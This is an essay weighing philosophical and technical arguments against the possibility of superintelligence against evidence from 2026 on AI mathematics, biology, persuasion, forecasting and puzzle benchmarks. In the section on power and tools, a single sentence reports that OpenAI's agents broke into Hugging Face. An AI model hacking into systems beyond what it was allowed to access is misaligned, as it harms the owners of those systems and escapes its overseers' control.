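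Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines* takes a stronger complaint, about meaning, from the economist Gary Smith. Any large body of data contains accidental patterns, and a program that doesn't know what the data mean may treat them as real. One search found that returns on shares in paperboard-container firms predicted the price of Bitcoin. A person sees at once that this is silly. But Smith points out that people have also published such patterns in good journals. The standard remedy is to test the pattern on fresh data, which a machine can do too.

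### The Chinese Room and the claim that consciousness comes first

The best-known argument that computers don't understand anything is John Searle's. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a set of rules in English for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules, matching shapes to other shapes, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program does the same, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

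Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system, of which the man is only a part. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and would still understand nothing. Others suggest connecting the program to cameras and limbs to link its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the cameras would only send him more symbols. Philosophers still disagree about whether his argument succeeds.

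For superintelligence it doesn't matter much, because the thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If someone passed in a question about how to design a vaccine, and the rules were good enough, a working design would come out. By Bostrom's definition, such a room could be superintelligent even if nobody in it understood a word.

Searle's position also supports Gilder's only in part. Searle believed that consciousness is a biological process that brains cause, much as stomachs cause digestion, and that a man-made machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think. He denied only that a program is enough for thought. Gilder told Marks that people are "created in the image of their Creator to be creative and conscious", a view that rules out far more than Searle's does.

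Gilder still needs to show that some intellectual work requires consciousness, and the evidence on that is mixed even for people. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described how the solution to a problem about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, thinking of something else. Much of the work had evidently gone on without his awareness. Gilder could reply that Poincaré had worked on the problem consciously for weeks beforehand and was a conscious being throughout. But a machine that did comparable work would be better evidence than any anecdote, if we could be sure it was not conscious.

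### Original work in mathematics

In 2018 Gilder said that a surprise from a machine is only a breakdown. Mathematics is a good place to test this claim, because a computer checks proofs written in Lean and will reject a proof if something has broken down.

In an early claim that proved wrong, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found old papers that Bloom had missed. This is useful, but Lovelace would have expected a machine to be able to do it.

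Seven months later the company had a real result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced ten more results in August, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

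Epoch AI then ran a more controlled test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered difficult and important. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access, and had to submit its answer in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, while four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In looser trials with larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, using more than $220,000 of computing.

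One of the five, the first problem on Bloom's website, is about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n such numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts.

Nobody had solved any of the 68 problems when the tests began, so Astra could not have looked up the answers, though it may well have combined published methods, as mathematicians do. Epoch AI also warns that the test may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take an enormous amount of work. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. But a success rate of 3% is low, and one man's choice of Erdős problems does not represent all of mathematics,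 let alone science.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of Bloom's 68 problems had solutions by the end of October, many of them from this release.

### What people have been able to check

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that only 127 of the results came with a Lean proof at first. By late November, about 42% had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*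 (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain possibly serious errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the accompanying paper contains the same proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found such a mismatch in the solution OpenAI published in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different proof from the one in the paper.

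A Lean proof also does not show whose idea it was. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The company has also said that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating this claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results.

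The best evidence of originality comes from people who know a problem well enough to recognise borrowed ideas. One of the October manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems it is intractable to find even slightly better approximate answers than known methods give. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, quotes her messages about the paper in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She calls it horribly written and many of its citations irrelevant, but she also says that it introduces a "completely new bizarre code", unlike those people had tried, and she expects to learn from it. The proof has a Lean certificate, so its strangeness is not a breakdown in Gilder's sense. On another problem, which Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, the model's answer was the opposite of what most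 experts expected.

### The disputed enzymes

Evidence from biology is much weaker, partly because no program can check a biological claim by reading it. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching genetic databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, they narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20, and one agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted to edit genes.

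Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same system for four years and identified its key parts more than a year earlier. The team had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. He worries that their work helped train later versions of Claude. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Irish Times.

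If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found something that experts had found but not published, which would still be impressive. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the case resembles that of GPT-5 and the old papers, except that the source was private. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work. It also notes that earlier research had already identified the enzyme itself, so Anthropic claims to have discovered only the pattern beside it. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and as of October no peer-reviewed journal had published the finding.

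### Results that would count against each side

No achievement by a machine could refute Searle, because he allows for any level of performance. An achievement could refute Gilder and Marks if they say what work a machine will never do. Gilder told Marks that AI "can do jobs that human beings define", so a machine that chose its own important questions would count against him. This may have happened already. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the October questions, and suspect that the model posed them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

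A more decisive experiment would train a model only on texts written before 1905 and test whether it could arrive at special relativity, which Einstein published that year. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has suggested tests of this kind. Success would be very hard to explain as retrieval. Failure would count against the view that present models can already do the most creative kind of science, but not against the claim that some future machine could.

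Smaller findings could also weaken the proponents' case. If outsiders eventually get access to OpenAI's model and can't reproduce its proofs, or if experts trace the main ideas to unpublished human work, the October results will look much less original. The case would also be weaker if machines kept succeeding only where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and has not published the ones the model failed to solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release those too, since they would show whether the failures have anything in common.

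## The view that superintelligence names nothing attainable

Someone can accept that brains are physical and that machines do original work, and still doubt that "superintelligence" describes anything people could build. Kelly thinks the word implies a scale of intelligence that does not exist. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people already have the highest kind of mind. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people already do many important tasks about as well as anything could, because chance limits how well they can be done, and they made predictions that experiments can test.

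### Kelly's many dimensions

Kelly (2017) wrote his essay to answer the question audiences ask him most, whether AIs will become so much smarter than people that humans lose their jobs and go extinct. He thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities, and he blames the worry on picturing it as a single quantity, like loudness, that is low in a small animal and high in a genius. It is easy to imagine turning such a quantity up further.

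He adds that engineers cannot maximise everything at once, so a general-purpose machine will do each job worse than a specialised one. He therefore expects many new kinds of mind, but none that is better than people at everything. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in the same year that all intelligence is specialised.

But a comparison does not always need a single scale. If one system does better than a person at every task on a long list, it is ahead however anyone weights the tasks. Bostrom's definition requires slightly less, since it covers only "virtually all" tasks. Kelly's argument therefore depends more on the trade-offs than on the lack of a single scale, and trade-offs are severe only when resources are tight. A penknife turns screws worse than a screwdriver does, but a toolbox can hold both a screwdriver and a good knife. A data centre could likewise run a specialist program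 for each job and another program to choose among them. This would cost more than running one program, but the idea is coherent.

A system also wouldn't have to surpass people on every measure to outmatch them. Humans decide where bloodhounds live, even though bloodhounds are better at following a scent.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. The 2017 paper uses the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. Length and weight may give different answers about whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger. This is a good answer to the charge that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it doesn't address Kelly's doubt that anyone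 can build the intelligence equivalent of a jumbo jet. Today's language models are more like the snake, because they can prove hard theorems and still fail at easier things.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, starts his argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) from the fact that any machine able to carry out a small set of basic operations can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A supercomputer is faster than a phone and stores more, but a phone with enough time and memory could compute the same things.

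Deutsch argues that people have crossed a similar threshold, because they can create explanations. He thinks a person could in principle understand any explanation, with notebooks and computers to help a limited memory, and he calls such beings universal explainers. Universality has no degrees, so a machine could be faster than a person or remember more, but it could not be a higher kind of thinker.

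He holds that the laws of physics allow a computer to think as people do, but he expects that writing the program will take a breakthrough in philosophy, because nobody yet knows how people create explanations.

Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Deutsch rules out only the last, a mind qualitatively better than a person's. Everything he says about universality is compatible with a very fast mind or an enormous organisation of ordinary ones. Something a person can do "in principle" may also take them a great deal of time. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second, and a woman with a pencil works through the same steps at one position a minute. She could do everything the program does, but she would need nearly two years to reproduce one second of its work, so she would run out of time in every game.

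Deutsch answers that people can add speed and memory to themselves too. Perhaps they can, but then human safety depends on people doing so before the machines get far ahead. His claim about explanations is also less secure than the fact about computers that inspired it, because mathematicians can prove that one computer can imitate another, but nobody has a comparable proof about understanding. A creature that lacked some higher ability might be unable to notice that it did.

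### Power, tools and ceilings

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kelly that nobody can rank species on one scale of intelligence, but they think power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more. Human power has grown enormously through tools and institutions over tens of thousands of years, though human brains have changed little. They therefore compare AI with people assisted by AI, who also become more powerful as the machines improve. They separately argue that adoption will be slow and that societies should make themselves resilient.

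The history of chess suggests a difficulty. In 1998 Garry Kasparov began promoting "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer, and for some years a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, if anything. The team still matches the machine, but only because it includes the machine. The comparison also assumes that people control the machine. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their hacking skill did not give anyone at OpenAI more power.

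Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that does not depend on tools. They think there are few real-world tasks at which human limitations are serious enough for AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess. At other tasks, they argue, much of the remaining error is "irreducible" because it comes from chance, which no amount of thought can remove, and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

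### What chaos rules out

Weather shows most clearly that such ceilings exist. In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If the starting error is e, it doubles every T days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size L, then the forecast lasts for

t = T × log₂(L/e)

days. The logarithm makes precision a very poor bargain. Suppose errors double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by 2 × log₂(1000), or about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise would extend it by only about 40. In the real atmosphere the gain is probably smaller still. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so there may be a date beyond which no improvement helps.

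*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), from the research project AI Impacts, argues that chaos makes some things unpredictable for any intelligence, however great. This is a sound objection to stories in which a machine foresees its opponents' every move and plans a flawless campaign years ahead.

It is much less of an obstacle to engineering, because engineers can often correct errors instead of predicting them. An error that doubles every two days grows by only about 1.5% in an hour, so a controller that measures and adjusts every hour can keep it small indefinitely. Dutch engineers design sea walls without knowing when the next storm will come. Strategy does not require foresight either, if one side has an edge. A casino cannot predict any spin of a fair roulette wheel with one zero, but a gambler who makes 10,000 equal bets on red has only about one chance in 300 of finishing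 ahead.

Chance limits how well anyone can do some tasks, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also requires that people already be near that limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to think they are. It compares the assumption to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and guessing that this must also be the speed of light. It suggests that a critic writing in 1980 would have taken the accuracy of professional pundits for the limit, but forecasting kept improving as researchers identified "superforecasters", people who reliably predict events better than others, and then found better ways to combine their forecasts.

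In his Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. He starts with evidence for a low ceiling, a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film takings. But sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams even. On the mostly geopolitical questions of the forecasting site Metaculus, professionals improved on a guess of 50% by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

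Alexander then asked how accurate the best possible AI might be if it improved on people by as much as various past advances had. If a market gave a 50% chance to an event that will happen, his hypothetical AIs would on average give it between 54% and 62%. These are rough guesses, which he partly describes as napkin mathematics, but they suggest a ceiling well short of omniscience and noticeably above the best people. He put the chance that AI would go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%.

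### The test on persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

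The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinal of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in opinion, in points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Movement they achieved | AI's lead over them |
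|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI. The best individual debater, who was in this coached group, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's.

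In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in typed conversation with strangers. They don't directly test the exact prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. A change of opinion on policy is not an action, and someone who gives pennies to a children's charity may be glad to have done it. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve a more direct test, such as talking people out of their savings.

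Hackenburg and colleagues also traced most of the AI's advantage to the length and speed of its replies. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, whether or not the claims were true. Deutsch could fairly point out that this looks like a faster mind and not a higher one. But speed was enough to win, and people who use an AI to persuade others have no reason to slow it down.

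The effect faded, though. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on the people who answered a second survey had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared by a follow-up about four and a half months later. An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to have a lasting influence on them.

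### The test on forecasting

In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, found that AI systems were roughly level with superforecasters on its set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth. The contest's questions covered many kinds of events, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

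The best of these systems come from start-ups that combine several companies' language models and give them extra data, so their success does not show that Metaculus's projection for standard models was too cautious. One tournament is also a small sample, and luck strongly affects who comes first among hundreds. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, appeared while the Cup was still under way and describes such successes as "exhibition results". He nevertheless thinks AI is now close to human performance, mostly because it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Much of the advantage comes from speed, as in the persuasion experiments.

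*ai is not normal technology* argues that events would soon falsify some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, including those about forecasting and persuasion. That still seems premature for forecasting. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of people using tools, and matching superforecasters does not refute that. On Alexander's rough scale, where a perfect forecaster scores 100, professionals scored 35, the best AI forecaster 30, and Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, 40 to 50. A run of clear wins against a team like Samotsvety would settle the matter. The trend in results already counts against any claim that AI will stop short of the best individual humans.

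In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the core of their thesis is its account of how AI and society affect each other, not any specific impact of AI. The guide came before the 2026 results, so it was not written to excuse them. On this reading, their broader thesis could hold even if both predictions failed, but their argument that people are already near the ceiling could not, because they chose these predictions to illustrate it.

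The forecasts that matter most to a strategist are harder to test. A general deciding whether to attack needs to know what will happen if he does and what will happen if he doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts Scott Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is preparing an experiment to measure the gap.

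## The view that present methods will not reach it

Some sceptics accept that superintelligence is possible but think that the AI companies are building the wrong kind of machine. The best-known of these critics each say that present systems lack a particular ingredient and so should keep failing at a particular kind of task. These predictions make their position easier to test than the arguments from mathematics or consciousness.

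### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks AI still needs a world model, a learned model of how the physical world behaves that a machine can use to predict the results of possible actions and choose among those actions. A driver uses one when she brakes because a ball has rolled into the road and a child may be running after it.

LeCun thinks language models lack a good world model because they learn from text, which is unusually easy to predict. A model can give a probability to every word that might come next, but it could not do the same for every possible next second of video from a busy street. His alternative is a design called JEPA. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* explains that JEPA learns abstract representations that keep the essentials of a scene. It does not try to predict every detail, so it might predict that the car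 ahead will turn left and ignore the leaves on the trees beside it.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to build these systems at a new company, AMI Labs. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, and hopes to sell to industry, robotics and health care. LeCun does not expect human-level results next year.

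LeCun's stated opinion of language models varies. In March The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quoted him as saying that they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". In June he told an audience in Paris that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". In July, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he considered them a dead end. If LeCun meant what he said in June, he accepts that language models could eventually succeed, and he disagrees with the companies mostly about speed.

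In a speech in Seoul in October, LeCun said that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that nobody has built a robot that can do a job without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere. A teenager, by contrast, can learn to drive in a few hours, according to a Chinese report of the speech, 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). But the teenager has already spent about 17 years watching things move and bumping into them, which LeCun thinks is how she got her world model. The fair comparison is therefore with a machine trained on years of video, rather than one trained only on text.

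### Marcus on rules and Larson on explanations

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks need explicit symbols. A rule such as "the output equals the input" applies to any input, including a new one. In the 1990s Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave them odd numbers, they still put a 0 at the end. He concluded that networks learn the patterns in their examples without learning the rule, so they will be unreliable on cases unlike those in their training. He wants hybrid systems that combine networks with the explicit rules of older AI. Large language models can copy strings that were not in their training data, but Marcus expects other failures of the same kind.

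Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, thinks machines lack a different ability, which he describes in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) as abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Suppose you come home to a wet kitchen floor. You can deduce only what follows from what you already know, and you can use induction only to generalise from how floors have got wet before. To guess that the freezer door has been open since breakfast, you have to think of a hypothesis that would explain what you see. Larson argues that abduction doesn't reduce to deduction or induction, that machine learning is a form of induction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction. He does not claim to have proved that it can't be done.

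Larson expected machines to fail at ordinary understanding. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", a reader knows that "it" is the trophy, and Larson thought that such judgements need abduction. Language models now resolve such pronouns well. Larson could say that they do this using patterns in an enormous amount of text, without guessing anything about trophies. But nobody programmed them to resolve pronouns, so the lack of a known method for programming abduction is weak evidence that training cannot produce it.

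### Mitchell's four fallacies

The computer scientist Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argued that researchers become overconfident because they make four mistaken assumptions:

- They assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell borrows a joke from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
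- They assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. Walking down a crowded pavement seems easy only because evolution has made people so good at it.
- They take their own vocabulary literally. If a benchmark has "reading comprehension" in its name, a high score sounds like evidence that a machine comprehends.
- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain, when human thought may depend on having a body and emotions.

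Mitchell argues that present methods lack common sense, which includes an infant's basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to form abstractions and see analogies. Networks can succeed in training without it by finding shortcuts, statistical associations that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions beside one.

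The same essay includes an arithmetic problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but a solver who subtracts the small ones gets 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

The fallacies Mitchell describes are good reasons to distrust a forecast, but they don't show that it is wrong. The evidence for the first is mixed. Deep Blue's victory at chess led to little else, but models that began by predicting text went on to write programs and prove theorems. Her evidence about bodies and emotions comes from people, so it leaves open whether a machine could be intelligent in some other way.

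### Marching disks from peg to peg

In June 2025 a team at Apple, including some of the researchers behind the kiwi problem, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which looked like strong support for Marcus. The team tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The other three were a counter-swapping game called Checker Jumping, a block-stacking task, and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present.

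Ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, on the easiest versions of the puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder versions, but beyond a certain level of difficulty both kinds scored close to zero. As the reasoning models approached that level, they began to write out less of their working, although their output limit allowed more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference.

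The length of the answer matters in the Tower of Hanoi. To move n disks, a player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then put the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

and since M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and 15 take 32,767.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that a model needs about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to write each move. The main models could produce at most 64,000 tokens. A full answer for 12 disks takes about 41,000, but one for 13 takes about 82,000, so a model with that limit could not have written it however well it reasoned. The reply also found that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three had no solution, yet the models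 had scored zero for failing to solve them. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

These objections explain only part of the result. The models' accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, well before they ran out of space, as Lawsen concedes. He suggests that they stopped early to save space, and some outputs did include a note that the list was being cut short. But Shojaee and colleagues, who dropped the disputed puzzles from a revised version, found that with eight disks the first mistake typically came at around move 40, and stopping early would not explain an illegal move.

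A small, steady error rate could explain much of the collapse, because the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* reports that one of LeCun's main objections to language models is that they produce text one token at a time, so their errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets N moves right with probability pᴺ. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time, which matches an error rate of one in every 150 moves. The same error rate would give about 81% success with five disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

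But that can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, and in River Crossing it failed after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so few were in the models' training data. This fits Marcus's account well.

Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025), admitted that many people would also fail with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to use a bare language model as a calculator, but it is less effective as an argument about superintelligence, because a model that can write and run the correct program has solved the puzzle. The formula also assumes that nobody catches the errors, whereas a computer checked every line of the Riemann proof.

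### Chollet's puzzles

The sceptic François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can train a system to almost any level of skill if they have enough data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills instead. If one person plays chess well after 50 games and another needs 5,000, the first is the better learner even if they now play equally well. Chollet thought that deep learning mostly reuses patterns from its training, so he expected it to fail at even simple tasks if they were new to it.

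His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of such tasks. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver must work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a simpler set that other researchers modelled on his, each "before" has several shapes stacked vertically, and each "after" has the same shapes without the top and bottom ones. The rules in both sets need only ideas that a young child has, such as objects, counting, and inside or outside. The tasks also test the ability to think of a hypothesis that explains a few examples, which Larson says machines lack.

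Language models did badly on the original ARC-AGI benchmark for years. In December 2024, a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% at its highest setting, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". In 2025 he and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, which has more complicated rules. o3 scored 3% on it and the average person scored 60%, according to the online post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

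ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. The ARC-AGI-3 scores in this table all come from ARC Prize's standard set-up.

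| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Winner of a contest with limited computing | 24.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Best reported model | over 92% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.37% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
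| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Part of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores may come from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, warns that models can overfit even carefully made puzzle sets once developers gather training data aimed at them. The games are harder to prepare for because ARC Prize keeps the ones it uses for scoring private, but a company could still build similar games and train its models on them.

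### Why Astra has two scores

Many people saw a different score for Astra, 99.9%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites as evidence that the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize measured both scores. They differ because each run used a different harness, the software that passes the game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that a test without any company's special settings gives a fair comparison.

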